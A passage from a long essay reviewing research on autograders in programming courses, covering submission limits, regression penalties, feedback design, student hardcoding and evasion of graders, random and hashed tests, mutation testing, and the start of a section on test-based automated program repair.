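The evidence from 2006 is a survey of 70 students who had used Marmoset in one programming course and were taking the next one. They answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table combines their answers into three groups.

| Question | Yes (4 or 5) | Neutral (3) | No (1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is your overall impression positive? | 53 | 12 | 5 |
| Do you prefer release testing to testing after the deadline? | 53 | 9 | 8 |
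| Could you make good use of the feedback? | 47 | 6 | 17 |
| Did it encourage you to start earlier? | 49 | 8 | 13 |
| Did it make you more relaxed and confident? | 24 | 20 | 26 |
| With secret tests, did you keep working after passing all the release tests? | 42 | 10 | 17 |

One student didn't answer the last question. The answers about confidence surprised the instructors, who suspected that some students had seen a test fail without understanding why or knowing how to fix it. Showing students a test's name but not its contents can leave them in that position.

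In a survey run by the people who built Marmoset, 70 percent of the students said that release testing had encouraged them to start earlier. But they were comparing their behaviour with what they imagined they would otherwise have done. The survey also missed everyone who had failed or dropped out after the first course, and those students may well have been the ones who started latest.

Spacco and colleagues also recorded students' work in much finer detail, collecting over 30,000 different versions of student code and about 400,000 test results in one semester of one course. They used these data mainly to improve a tool that finds bugs in Java programs, not to measure when students started or whether tokens raised their scores.

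The researchers couldn't compare courses before and after Marmoset, because it arrived with a new curriculum that switched the first two courses from C and C++ to Java. They also considered it ethically difficult to give the system to some students and deny it to others. One instructor thought some students had started earlier, but found others very stubborn. The instructor could see who had submitted nothing by 24 hours before the deadline and spoke to some of them, but worried about creating a "big brother atmosphere".

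*Towards improving programming habits to create better computer science course outcomes* (Spacco, Fossati and colleagues, 2013) later analysed a large set of Marmoset data from a second-level programming course. Students who started earlier tended to get better scores, but there was little evidence that students started particularly early. Students seemed to use their tokens quite effectively to get feedback and improve their programs.

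This weakens the main argument for tokens, though it doesn't contradict the survey, since a student who starts two days before the deadline instead of the night before has still started late. The link between early starts and good scores doesn't support the argument, because well-organised students probably start early and score well with or without tokens. When scores rise after a look at the hidden tests, it is also hard to tell whether the look helped, since programs usually improve as students keep working on them.

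The evidence lacks a comparison of similar students working under different rules. *Reducing Procrastination on Programming Assignments via Optional Early Feedback* (2025) came closer, with a related incentive: detailed test results that students could get only if they worked early. It compared the autumn 2021 students, who had this option, with those who took the course the term before, but students in different terms may differ in other ways. A course that already uses Marmoset could avoid that problem by randomly assigning students tokens that return after 12 or 24 hours. Nobody would lose access to the system, which removes most of the ethical objection.

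## The University of British Columbia: a penalty for every drop in score

A third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia limited how often students could use its autograder, but its teachers decided that this was not enough. Students worked in pairs on a large project and could request a grade once every 12 hours, less often than Marmoset's three release tokens a day allowed. According to Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, students still tweaked their code, submitted it as often as they could and let the results direct their work. In the paper's words, "they are learning the grader, not learning the concepts".

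The first part of the project averaged about 1,050 lines of code, and the autograder ran 42 hidden tests on it. In autumn 2019, 8.5% of submissions scored lower than the one before. The course also gave marks for the coverage of a pair's own tests, and this coverage often lagged behind the grade. The teachers took this as a sign that many pairs used the autograder to check whether their program worked and wrote their own tests afterwards.

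The University of California, Berkeley has seen the same habit. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) describes courses where students can run a set of tests on their own computers at any time, and many now edit and test in one continuous loop. This helps them when they would otherwise be stuck, but they may also grow dependent on the feedback. Several courses have tried limiting the number of attempts per period.

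### Half of every drop

In the winter term of 2020, Baniassad and colleagues introduced a "regression penalty". Whenever a pair's score fell from one submission to the next, the pair permanently lost points equal to half the drop. A pair whose score fell from 89 to 87 could then reach at most 99.

Suppose a pair scores 60, 72, 68, 85, 83 and 95. Its best score is 95, and it loses 2 points for the 4-point drop and 1 point for the 2-point drop, which leaves 92. Because the rule was new, the teachers forgave each pair's worst drop, so this pair would lose only 1 point and end with 94.

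The teachers presented the rule as a lesson about working life. They compared submitting to the autograder to releasing a program to a client, and a release should never break something that used to work. Kattis defends its secret tests with a similar comparison.

The British Columbia rule penalizes only drops in score, so a wrong guess that leaves the score unchanged carries no penalty, whereas a rejected attempt in an ICPC contest can add penalty minutes. Suppose a student has written `no_ties` from the first section and somehow learns that the input (5, 5, 2) fails. Adding a special case for that input can only raise the score. Overfitting to the tests usually doesn't break working code, so the rule usually doesn't penalize it.

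### Half as many submissions

| | Autumn 2019, no penalty | Winter 2020, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 163 | 137 |
| Average calls to the autograder | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2% |
| Pairs with at least one drop | 46% | 6.5% |
| Pairs with two or more drops | 18% | 0.7% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

Of the 137 pairs in the second term, 6.5% is nine pairs and 0.7% is one. If the teachers forgave the worst drop on this part of the project, at most one pair could have lost marks to the rule. The threat of a penalty seems to have been enough to discourage drops in score.

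At the end of the term, the teachers asked students whether and how the penalties had changed the way they did the project. They kept the question open-ended to avoid suggesting answers. Of the 241 students who replied, 209 said the penalties had influenced them. Being more careful came up in 163 replies, 83 students mentioned testing their own code more, and 76 spoke well of the rule. Another 50 mentioned stress, though 19 of them were still positive about the penalties, and 36 felt that the rule brought undue risk.

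One student had relied on the autograder in earlier courses instead of writing thorough tests, and now had to write them. Another, whose partner usually finished a day or two later, tended to accept the first mark the pair received because it was "better safe than sorry".

According to the paper's abstract, students tested their code far more than they would have without the penalty, but the evidence is what about a third of them wrote in answer to an open question. Nobody could check their answers, because the teachers had dropped the marks for test coverage that term and many students then didn't hand in their tests. The real share may be higher than a third, since some students who tested more may not have thought to mention it.

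### What else changed

The study compares two successive terms, without random assignment. The project, the time allowed and the number of students per teaching assistant were the same, and the students had similar backgrounds. But the teachers made several other changes along with the penalty, and these push the results in different directions.

Removing the 12-hour wait should have increased submissions, and forgiving the worst drop made the penalty milder, so the fall in submissions counts more strongly in the rule's favour. However, the teachers also gave students smoke tests, which are simple checks that a program runs at all on the grading system. Students could run these on unfinished code, so the tests may have replaced some calls to the autograder, though only 14 students mentioned them.

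A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a call to the autograder. The course's 2019 records could not separate requests for a grade from uploads that partners made to share code. The system graded every upload and kept the best score, so uploading unfinished work could not lower a grade. Baniassad and colleagues counted all of these uploads except those that improved only test coverage. In 2020, pairs could lose marks by uploading unfinished work to the main copy of the project, so they had a reason to keep it in a separate copy until it was ready. Keeping unfinished code elsewhere may explain part of the fall in submissions, and perhaps much of the fall in score drops.

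Baniassad and colleagues reply that students knew the system graded every upload, and that even an upload without a grade request returned comments on coding style. That explains why students uploaded freely, but it doesn't show that they relied on the hidden tests, since they saw those results only on request. The average pair also made only nine uploads of any kind, which is modest for students who supposedly submitted as often as they could. Each part of the project in this course lasted three weeks (Zamprogno, Holmes and Baniassad, 2020, *Nudging Student Learning Strategies Using Formative Feedback in Automatically Graded Assessments*), so the 12-hour rule would have allowed about 42 looks at the results.

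### The missing ten points

The median grade fell by one point and the mean by ten, so weaker pairs must have lost far more than strong ones. The upper half of the class scored between 97 and 100 in the first term and between 96 and 100 in the second, so its average fell by at most 4 points. For the overall mean to fall by ten, the lower half's average must have dropped by at least 16 points, and probably by about 20.

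Baniassad and colleagues found 13 reports from students who thought the penalties had hurt their grade. One otherwise strong pair hesitated so long that it missed the deadline. The other 12 reached 90 to 95% and stopped because they thought a perfect score wasn't worth the risk of a penalty. None of these 12 had had a drop in score yet, so their next attempt would have carried no penalty.

These cases explain little of the 10-point fall. Twelve pairs gave up at most 10 points each and one lost at most 100, which totals at most 220 points, or 1.6 per pair across the class. The average penalty was at most 1.45 points, the figure if none was forgiven. Together, these losses and the penalties account for at most about 3 of the 10 points.

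For the rest, the paper conjectures that risk-free submissions had inflated the earlier grades and that the new grades reflected students' skill more accurately. That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if weaker pairs had lost help they needed. The paper's conclusion that the penalty worked "while only slightly decreasing the median final grade" is true of the median but leaves out the students a teacher would worry about most.

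The course already had a way to tell the two explanations apart. Zamprogno and colleagues describe two sets of hidden tests for each part of the project. Students could request results from one set while they worked, but saw no results from the other, held-out set until after the deadline. If free submissions had inflated the grades, pairs in 2019 should have done noticeably better on the first set than on the held-out set, and the penalty should have narrowed the gap. If weaker pairs had lost useful help, their scores should have fallen on both sets. Baniassad and colleagues report only a single grade, so readers can't make this comparison.

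### A cap on attempts instead

*AutoER* (Foss, 2022) compared the same penalty with a plain limit on attempts in a database course at the university's Okanagan campus. Students built a diagram of a database, and the software compared it piece by piece with the instructor's hidden answer. A student who asked for a check might learn that one kind of element had earned 0.8 out of 1.2 marks, but not which of those elements were wrong.

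In summer 2021, a class of 44 students could check their work as often as they liked, even in exams. They averaged 25 checks on the midterm question and 57 on the final exam question. On the final, 21 of the 41 students who used the software had their score drop at least six times, and those 21 averaged 90 checks. Foss interprets this as students relying on trial and error instead of knowledge of the course.

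In the autumn, 180 students took the course, and their exams had either a limit of seven attempts or a regression penalty. Checks fell to about 5 on the midterm and 6 on the final. The average grade on the midterm question fell only slightly, from 93% to 92%. On the final it fell from 88% to 75%, but students also had half an hour less for that exam.

The autumn midterm comes closest to a proper experiment, because the software assigned each student's policy at random. A setup error made the groups unequal, with 50 students under the limit and 122 under the penalty. Students under the limit scored 95% and made 3 checks on average, while those under the penalty scored 94% and made 5. The difference in scores is well within chance.

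On the final, students could choose their policy. The 137 who chose the limit averaged 71% with 5 checks, while the 35 who chose the penalty averaged 62% with 14. Foss warns that stronger students may have avoided the penalty because it was permanent, while weaker ones may have wanted the unlimited attempts. The students who chose the limit also scored 3 points higher in the course as a whole. *Evaluation of Submission Limits and Regression Penalties to Improve Student Behavior* (2023), the published paper on the same 224 students, concludes that submission limits lead to better educational outcomes. The midterm, where policies were assigned at random, doesn't support that, so the claim depends on the final, where students chose their own.

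The marking scheme suggests one reason why a penalty might leave more guessing than a limit on attempts does. As part of the task, students chose one of four labels for how many items on one side of a relationship can belong to an item on the other. A correct label earned a quarter of a mark and a wrong one earned nothing, so a student could try all four in turn without the score falling. A limit of seven attempts makes this harder in a diagram with many labels, but a penalty for drops has no effect on it.

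Most students preferred the limit. Of the 121 who had worked under the penalty in the midterm and answered the final question with the software, 90 switched to the limit, while 47 of the 50 who had worked under the limit kept it.

### Feedback at once or on fixed dates

A teacher can also decide when students see the results. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) compares two years of a first-year course for engineers in which students had 20 days to program a puzzle game in C.

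In 2019, 952 students submitted a project with ten tasks. They could hand in unfinished work before either of two optional deadlines, 12 and 17 days into the project, and then received an email with the share of tests passed on each task. The final grade used the same tests. In 2020, 918 students submitted a project with seven tasks and got results immediately, but only during the last five days. The first two submissions of each task were free, and every further one added a 10% penalty, up to 70%.

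Average marks were almost the same, at 86.8% in 2019 and 88.7% in 2020. Students worked right up to the fixed dates in 2019 and spread their submissions more evenly in 2020. In both years, students who first submitted later were more likely to fail.

Leinonen and colleagues looked separately at students who had failed the first half of the course. In 2019, those who used the first early deadline averaged 72.7% on the project, those who started with the second averaged 69.5%, and those who submitted only at the end averaged 40.2%. In 2020 the relationship was less clear, and a sizeable group submitted late and scored at or near zero. Leinonen and colleagues suggest that fixed dates help weaker students by making it clear when to start. This is reasonable, but like the early starters at Maryland, the students who used the early deadlines may simply have been better organised.

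Students were happier with the feedback under the fixed dates. In 2019, 87.5% agreed that they had received helpful feedback on their progress, compared with 71.7% in 2020, although overall satisfaction with the course was similar. The paper describes this as surprising because it counts more penalty-free feedback in 2020. But students had more chances to repair their work without penalty in 2019, when they could get two sets of results and still submit an improved version of every task. In 2020, the second submission used up the free allowance, so a student could repair each task only once without penalty. The pandemic had also moved about half of the 2020 term online.

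### Pass or fail, or the expected answer

All of these policies limit feedback on the assumption that frequent submission is a bad habit. Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, suspected that students might instead submit often because the feedback is bad. They divided 46 students in a second programming course among three lab sessions, none of which limited submissions. Whenever students uploaded code, the first session saw what each test checked and whether the code had passed. The second also saw the expected output next to the program's own, and the third saw all of this plus hints for common mistakes.

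| Feedback | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 70 | 64 | 80 |
| Plus expected and actual output | 95 | 86 | 84 |
| Plus hints | 95 | 94 | 92 |

The students who saw only passes and failures did worse and uploaded code more often, especially in the last three days before a deadline. Without the other groups for comparison, they would have looked like students abusing the autograder. Hao and colleagues argue that these students kept submitting because the feedback didn't help them. The hints made no statistically significant difference, but with 15 students per group, only a large effect would have shown up.

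The result is awkward for anyone who wants to keep tests hidden, but a student who sees a test's expected output can hardcode it. The marks come from the same assignments that the feedback guided, so they don't show whether students understood their mistakes or just fitted their programs to the outputs. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025), which followed an introductory Python course at five American community colleges, has the same limitation. Students who checked the feedback more often tended to get higher scores, and submissions made after checking it tended to score higher than those made after ignoring it. However, diligent students probably check more and score higher anyway.

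Before the penalty was introduced, Zamprogno and colleagues tried a third kind of message in the British Columbia project course. Their autograder had listed every failed test by name. Students picked a test and tried to make it pass, asked for hints about it on the course forum, or lost time on rare cases while a main feature was still broken. The teachers replaced the list with 14 features of the project, such as sorting, and showed only how many tests passed for each.

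To match tests with features, they broke one feature at a time in the reference solution and noted which tests failed. Switching off sorting left some results in the right order by accident, so they shuffled the results instead.

A pair might now see that it passed three of the four tests for "less than" and none for "and". The fourth test probably combines the two, so the pair should repair "and" first. The pair can work this out without seeing any inputs or expected outputs.

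All 384 students that term got the grouped results. The median score was one point higher than among the 380 students the term before, the mean was one point lower, and forum posts fell from 3.0 to 2.2 per student. In a survey question about what they did after a bad result, 146 of the 237 students with usable answers said they went back to their own tests, and 87 said they wrote new ones. The paper gives no matching figures for the earlier term, so we can't tell how many would have done this anyway. Still, students could do little else with the message, because it contains nothing they could copy into a program.

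### The same message can teach and leak

In the two studies that discouraged repeated submissions, students submitted at most half as often, yet the typical mark hardly changed on the British Columbia project or the Okanagan midterm. Many of the extra submissions therefore seem to have helped students little. The evidence is less reassuring for the weakest students. Their marks account for most of the ten-point fall in British Columbia, and in Leinonen's course, the weakest students who got early feedback did far better than those who got none.

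The content of the feedback probably matters as much as how often students get it. A bare score teaches students little, but it is enough to guide guesses, as the four labels in the database diagrams show. An expected output helps more with an honest mistake but is also the easiest to hardcode. The name of a feature falls between the two, and only it sends students back to the assignment.

None of these studies tested students afterwards on a similar task without feedback, or reported separate scores on held-out tests. Their evidence of gaming is also indirect, because they counted submissions and drops in score. A study of a first-year course in Lübeck instead looked for hardcoded answers in the programs themselves.

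## A first-year course in Lübeck: students who passed the tests without solving the task

Nane Kratzke teaches programming at the Lübeck University of Applied Sciences in Germany. In an unfinished version of one student's program, he happened to notice a line of code, unrelated to the assignment, that printed details of the grading system. The line was gone from the final submission. He then began to search his students' work systematically for attempts to cheat the grading system.

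*Smart Like a Fox* (Kratzke, 2019) reports on two first-semester Java courses from winter 2018/19, one with 113 computer science students and the other with 79 information technology and design students. Virtual Programming Lab, a plug-in for the teaching platform Moodle, graded all the assignments. Students could work on them at home, in class or in groups. Those who solved more than half could take a special test that offered a 10% bonus on the written exam, so tricking the grader could bring a student closer to the bonus but wouldn't be enough to pass the exam.

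### Six ways to look for tricks

The two courses produced 3,344 submissions, too many for Kratzke to read. Each week, a script picked out six kinds for him:

- the ten submissions that students had sent to the grader most often
- the ten with the most saved versions
- the ten that ended with full marks after unusually low scores along the way
- those with more conditions and `return` statements than 95% of the others
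- those with commands that rarely help to solve a task but might interfere with the grader
- ten more at random

He then read these programs and looked for patterns. Neither the students nor the advisers in the weekly lab sessions knew about the search, and students he caught faced no consequences. Kratzke reports inspecting 570 submissions, although the weekly samples in his table add up to 606. He found 105 tricks.

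| What the student's program did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to the known tests | 66 |
| Evading the technique that the assignment required | 31 |
| Redirecting the work to the reference solution | 6 |
| Tampering with the reported mark | 2 |

In the redirection cases, the student's program got its answers from the grader's reference solution. In the two tampering cases, it tried to make the grader report a mark the student hadn't earned.

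### A list of memorised answers

Kratzke explains the patterns with one small task, which is to count how often a character occurs in a text, treating capital and small letters alike. The assignment gives four examples. Looking for "a" in "Abc" gives 1, "A" in "abc" gives 1, "x" in "ABC" gives 0, and "!" in "!!!" gives 3. Here are an honest solution and an overfitted one, rewritten in Python:

```python
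def count_char(c, s):
    c, s = c.lower(), s.lower()
    n = 0
    for x in s:
        if x == c: n += 1
    return n

def memorised(c, s):
    if (c, s) == ("a", "Abc"): return 1
    if (c, s) == ("A", "abc"): return 1
    if (c, s) == ("x", "ABC"): return 0
    if (c, s) == ("!", "!!!"): return 3
    return 42
```

Both pass all four examples. On any other input, `memorised` returns 42, so it gives 42 as the number of times "b" appears in "bob". Such a program needs a condition for each memorised answer, so the script's search for programs with many conditions was very effective at finding them.

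A teacher might therefore limit the number of `return` statements, but Kratzke shows that students can easily get around such a limit. They can join all the inputs that have the same answer into one long condition, so the program needs only one `return` for each different answer, or three for the four examples. A student who stores the answer in a variable needs only one `return` in total.

### A loop that looks like recursion

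The programs in the second row of the table gave correct answers but didn't use the method the assignment asked for. In Kratzke's experience, this happens mainly with more formal techniques such as recursion, where a function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of it. Beginners tend to fall back on the loops they already know. Suppose the assignment is to count characters recursively:

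```python
def recursive(c, s):
    if s == "": return 0
    first = 1 if s[0].lower() == c.lower() else 0
    return first + recursive(c, s[1:])

def pretend(c, s, n=None):
    if n is None: return pretend(c, s, 0)
    for x in s:
        if x.lower() == c.lower(): n += 1
    return n
```

To count "a" in "Abc", `recursive` counts 1 for the "A" and calls itself on "bc", then on "c", and finally on the empty text. `pretend` looks recursive at a glance because it also calls itself, but it does so only once, and the second call does all the counting in an ordinary loop. Kratzke's Java example achieves the same effect with two methods that share a name.

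Hidden tests don't help here, because the two functions return the same count for every text that both can process. They differ only on very long texts. Under Python's default settings, `recursive`, the genuine solution, crashes on a text of several thousand characters, while `pretend` handles it. How a program reaches its answer doesn't matter in an olympiad, but it does in a course that teaches recursion.

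### What the counts can show

Kratzke found students using such tricks in their first semester, but his counts don't show how common the tricks are. He found 105 in the 570 programs he inspected, about 18%, which overstates the rate because he chose most of those programs for looking suspicious. The 105 are about 3% of all 3,344 submissions, which probably understates the rate because he didn't read the rest. He also writes that about 15% of students exploited the automatic grader, but his table counts submissions, not students, and he warns readers against drawing quantitative conclusions.

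The relative frequencies of the tricks are doubtful too. One of the six searches happened to be ideal for finding overfitting, while none targeted evasion. Kratzke may also have added checks to the grader when he discovered a new trick, which would have made that trick hard to repeat. Overfitting fell from 30 cases in the first three weeks to 3 in the last two, and he suggests that students became better programmers. But the number of submissions also fell by more than three quarters between those periods, and the new checks may have deterred some students.

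Kratzke inspected all 38 submissions from the last week because there were so few. He found 12 tricks, 11 of them evasions. That would be almost a third of the submissions, but they came from two computer science assignments, and submitting wasn't mandatory. The rate of evasion also depends on whether an assignment requires a particular technique.

The ten random submissions per week came to about a hundred over the term. They could have shown roughly how often programs that didn't look suspicious contained tricks, but Kratzke doesn't report a separate count for them.

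### Should a course hide its test inputs?

Kratzke argues against relying only on hidden inputs and expected outputs to stop students from memorising them, because he thinks students should always know why they lost marks. The experiment by Hao and colleagues gives him some support, since students who saw only passes and failures did worse than those who saw expected outputs. Kratzke recommends random tests, checks of the code's structure, and a strict separation between the student's program and the grader.

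In his scheme, random tests would be worth a substantial share of the marks. The generator should target likely mistakes, such as stopping one character too early, because purely random inputs can be too easy. If a generator draws a five-character text and the character to look for from the 95 printable characters on a keyboard, the correct count is 0 about 92% of the time, so a function that always returns 0 would earn about that share of the marks for those tests. A better generator would use only a few letters, in both upper and lower case. For texts, Kratzke got promising results by writing a pattern and having the computer generate random texts that match it.

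To catch evasion, an inspection tool breaks the program into its grammatical parts, searches them for forbidden constructs, such as any loop outside the main method, and deducts marks. JEdUnit, Kratzke's testing framework for Java courses, does this with ready-made inspections that teachers can switch on or off, and it also generates random tests. Inspections have gaps, just as tests do, because the teacher has to anticipate each way around the required technique. A rule against loops catches `pretend`, but a student could replace the loop with Python's built-in `count` function. A rule that the function must call itself wouldn't help either, because `pretend` already calls itself.

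Kratzke would counter redirection and tampering by running the student's program and the grader as separate processes that exchange only inputs and outputs. Contest judges already work this way, because contest programs read an input and print an answer. Courses usually test individual functions, and the common testing tools run the student's code together with the grader's. Kratzke knew of none that separated them. Gradescope's *Code Autograder Best Practices*, a guide from a grading service many instructors use, now recommends separate processes and advises that the grader should decide whether an output is correct.

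His objection to hiding tests is weaker if the secrecy is temporary. Gradescope suggests delaying the release of some tests to discourage students from writing code to fit them, while keeping a few simple ones visible so that students can check that they submitted properly. After the deadline, students can see exactly why they lost marks and can no longer use the information for hardcoding. But the information comes too late to help them improve the program, which was the complaint that led to Marmoset. A course can also explain why students lost marks without revealing the test inputs, as the University of British Columbia did when it reported results by feature.

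Hidden tests may also teach students to test their own work. *How do students test software units?* (2021) studied students who had finished an introductory programming course but had not been formally taught testing. They didn't test systematically, although most of them thought they did. If the grader shows such students every input, they have little reason to discover that they don't. But hiding the inputs doesn't teach them how to choose good ones, so both sides of this debate can cite the finding.

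A grader that draws new random inputs for each submission can show students which inputs their programs failed on, because memorising them does not help on the next attempt. The inputs are secret only until the grader has used them.

If the inputs change on every run, marks depend partly on luck. Gradescope warns that a program with a bug may then pass only some of the time, which makes the bug hard to find. Suppose a bug affects one input in 100 and the grader tries 50 inputs. The program passes with a probability of 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, so two students with the same bug can get different marks. If the best result counts, a student who submits the same program three times has a 94% chance of passing at least once. With 500 inputs, the chance of passing a single run falls to under 1%.

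Gradescope recommends fixing the seed, the number that determines which random inputs the computer generates, so that staff can reproduce a failure. Using one seed for the whole assignment is fair because all students face the same inputs, but the course must keep those inputs secret to prevent hardcoding. Using a different seed for each submission allows the course to show failed inputs, but makes results depend partly on luck.

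A teacher can also vary the task. Katan's *Assessment for gamers* describes a series of detective-themed programming puzzles at Goldsmiths in London. After five failed attempts, a student has to wait a while and then gets a newly generated variant. There is no other penalty, and students may try as often as they need. In the first run on campus, students averaged 138 submissions each over ten weeks, and the average grade was about 91%. The number of submissions shows that the puzzles got students to practise, but a high grade on an exercise with unlimited attempts is weak evidence of how well they would do with limited ones.

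### Random tests in a course of 1,400 students

*Fuzz Testing Projects in Massive Courses* (Sridhara, Hou and colleagues, 2016) describes the use of random tests on a much larger scale, in an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students wrote a simulator for a dice game called Hog. Two players take turns rolling up to ten dice and adding up the points, and the first to end a turn with at least 100 points wins. In the project's hardest question, students had to write the main loop, which plays a whole game.

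The staff had written nine tests for this question by hand. A program that passed all nine then had to play 100 randomly generated games. The input for each game fixed both players' strategies and every dice roll, so there was only one correct result, which the staff computed with their reference solution.

The tests ran on the students' own computers, so the staff couldn't include the reference solution. If they had included the correct results, students could have hardcoded them. The staff instead combined all 100 results into a single hash, which can't be turned back into the results, and sent students only that. A program passed if its own 100 results produced the same hash. If it failed, the student wasn't told which game had gone wrong.

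Of the 1,355 students who attempted the question, 656 (48.4%) wrote a version that passed all nine handwritten tests but still contained an error that random testing found. Most of the errors were ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting to switch players after a turn, so the figure measures how weak the nine tests were, not how many students cheated. Sridhara and colleagues conclude that half the course would have moved on with a wrong program. This is plausible because students took a full pass as a sign that they could continue, though some might have found the mistake later. The result covers only one question, the hardest in the project.

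The experiment supports Kratzke's remedy only in part. It shows that random inputs catch wrong programs that a teacher's own tests miss, but it doesn't measure hardcoding, which the hash had already made impractical. Random inputs also can't detect evasion.

The Berkeley group also checked whether 100 games were enough by running saved versions of the students' code on 1,000 random games. They found 22,375 wrong versions. A single game exposed 71.6% of them, and the first 100 games exposed 92.7%. Some students had therefore received full marks for a wrong program. The next 440 or so games exposed few others, until game 546 required the tens digit of a three-digit number, which many students had calculated incorrectly.

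Liu and colleagues relied on a far shorter plateau when they judged 100 random inputs to be enough for AtCoder. A teacher who thought of three-digit scores could have caught the same mistake with one handwritten test.

Handwritten tests can't cover everything either. Sridhara and colleagues counted 1,235 different errors, treating two wrong versions as having the same error if they gave the same results in all 1,000 games. The ten most common errors accounted for 41% of the wrong versions, and the rest were spread over the rarer ones. Random tests are cheap by comparison. Running all 173,468 saved versions through 1,000 games each took about three hours and cost $7.53 in computer rental.

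Students took a median of 3.4 hours to fix an error found by the random test, compared with 18 minutes for the handwritten tests. In a survey with 1,245 responses, 46% of students said they had spent at least an hour on such errors, and 19% said more than four hours. Some of that time reflects harder bugs, since programs reached the random test only after passing the other nine. The hash also made it difficult for anyone to help. Students who asked for help had to share their code privately, and the median wait for an instructor's reply was 2.3 hours, compared with 37 minutes for public questions about the project.

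Kratzke worried about this drawback of secrecy. Sridhara and colleagues describe a way to give students more information, in which staff record the state of the reference solution at every step so that students can see exactly where their program first differs. But this record contains the correct results, so students could hardcode them if the games stayed the same.

### Trying out the tests on broken programs

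Before students submit anything, a teacher can check the tests by running them on programs known to be wrong. Contest juries write such programs by hand, but a tool can also generate mutants like those in the AtCoder study, but by slightly altering the reference solution. Each mutant resembles a nearly correct student submission. If the tests accept a mutant, the teacher can see which test is missing.

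Clegg, McMinn and Fraser (2020), in *The Influence of Test Suite Properties on Automated Grading of Programming Exercises*, show why the choice of tests matters even when they catch the error. Their example is a function that should return a number without its minus sign, but returns negative numbers unchanged. If the mark is the share of tests passed, the same faulty function can earn almost anything:

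| Inputs in the tests | Mark |
|---|---|
| 42 | 100% |
| −42 | 0% |
| 42 and −42 | 50% |
| 42, −42 and 0 | 67% |
| 42, −42 and −10 | 33% |

To measure this effect, they generated mutants of nine Java classes and graded them with thousands of randomly assembled sets of 10 to 100 tests. The average mark was 96.5%. A given mutant's mark varied from one test set to another with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, nearly as much as the 3.5 points that the average mutant lost. Smaller sets gave less consistent marks. For a class that simulates a lift, the standard deviation was about 9.5 points with 10 tests and 2.6 with 100.

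Each of these mutants contained only one error, whereas students often make several. Clegg, McMinn and Fraser therefore repeated the experiment in *Diagnosability, Adequacy & Size* (2022) with real student solutions to five Java classes. The average standard deviation rose to 10.1 points. This probably exaggerates the problem for a real course, because some of the sampled sets contained only a few tests. The class with the largest variation, 14.2 points, had eight tests to draw from, while the one with the smallest, 3.8 points, had 50.

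They advise teachers to make sure the tests run every line of the reference solution, to avoid testing some lines much more heavily than others, and to try the tests on broken programs. As on AtCoder, running every line isn't enough. In the lift class, some test sets that did so still gave full marks to a mutant that started with one passenger already on board.

The method works only if mutants resemble the mistakes students make. Clegg, North and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Student Mistakes to Evaluate the Fairness of Automated Grading*, proposed changes designed to imitate beginners' errors. Clegg (2021), in *The Application of Mutation Testing to Enhance the Automated Assessment*, then took wrong solutions to real assignments and checked whether each test that a solution failed also caught at least one mutant. On average, 98.3% of the wrong solutions failed only tests that also caught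 a mutant. The only exceptions were three programs that failed all the tests.

This is encouraging but weaker than it looks. A test can catch a mutant and still miss the student's mistake, and a teacher who sees the mutant caught may not go on to write a test that catches both. *On the use of mutation analysis for evaluating student test suite quality* found a moderately strong correlation between the share of mutants that a set of tests caught and the share of faulty student programs it caught. But mutants inherit the structure of the reference solution, and for a handful of the students' errors, the tool would have needed new kinds of changes or a starting program with a different structure.

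In Clegg's thesis, 8% to 13% of the mutants, depending on the tool, behaved exactly like the reference solution, and a teacher has to pick these out by hand.

Even a perfect result on mutants doesn't protect a course against hardcoding. Here are five mutants of `count_char`, with the example from Kratzke's assignment that catches each one:

| Change to `count_char` | Example that catches it | Result | Correct |
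|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't convert the text to small letters | "a" in "Abc" | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't convert the character to a small letter | "A" in "abc" | 0 | 1 |
| Starts counting at 1 | "x" in "ABC" | 1 | 0 |
| Stops after the first match | "!" in "!!!" | 1 | 3 |
| Ignores the last character | "!" in "!!!" | 2 | 3 |

The four examples catch all five mutants, so they are good tests for honest mistakes, but `memorised` also passes all four. Every mutant of the reference solution is an attempt to count characters, and `memorised` isn't. Adding more visible examples would only make its list longer, so the teacher can catch it only with an input that the student hasn't seen.

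## Program repair tools checked with tests from a student course

In the 2010s, researchers built tools that fix bugs without a programmer, an approach they called automated program repair. Such a tool receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and changes the code until every test passes. It has no description of the task, so it counts any program that passes the tests as fixed. Most early studies of test-based repair judged the repairs with the same tests the tools had used.

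### Three repairs of one function

Suppose a museum charges adults 10 and children under 12 only 5, and takes 2 off the adult price on Sundays. This function wrongly gives children the discount too:

```python
def ticket(age, day):
    price = 10
    if age < 12: price = 5
    if day == "Sunday": price = price - 2
    return price
```

The visible tests are an adult of 30 on a Monday (10), a child of 8 on a Monday (5) and a child of 8 on a Sunday (5). The function fails only the last, where it returns 3. Each of these repairs passes all three tests:

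| Repair | Adult of 30 on a Sunday (correct: 8) | Child of 9 on a Sunday (correct: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the Sunday line | 10, wrong | 5 |
| Add `if age == 8: return 5` at the top | 8 | 3, wrong |
| Copy the children's line to just before `return` | 8 | 5 |

The first repair deletes a feature that no test checks, and the second is hardcoded. Only the third is correct, but the visible tests don't distinguish it from the other two.

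GenProg, one of the best-known tools, finds which parts of the program run during failing tests and makes random changes there. It scores each changed program by a weighted count of the tests it passes, then combines and alters the better ones until one passes every test or time runs out. TrpAutoRepair tries one random edit at a time and discards it at the first failed test. Both tools can only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. With luck, they could produce the first or third repair of `ticket`, but not the second, because `age == 8` appears nowhere in the function.

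### Two sets of tests for each assignment

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how often such repairs fail on tests the tool never used. The researchers needed many faulty programs, each with two thorough sets of tests, and found them in an introductory C course of about 200 students at the University of California, Davis.

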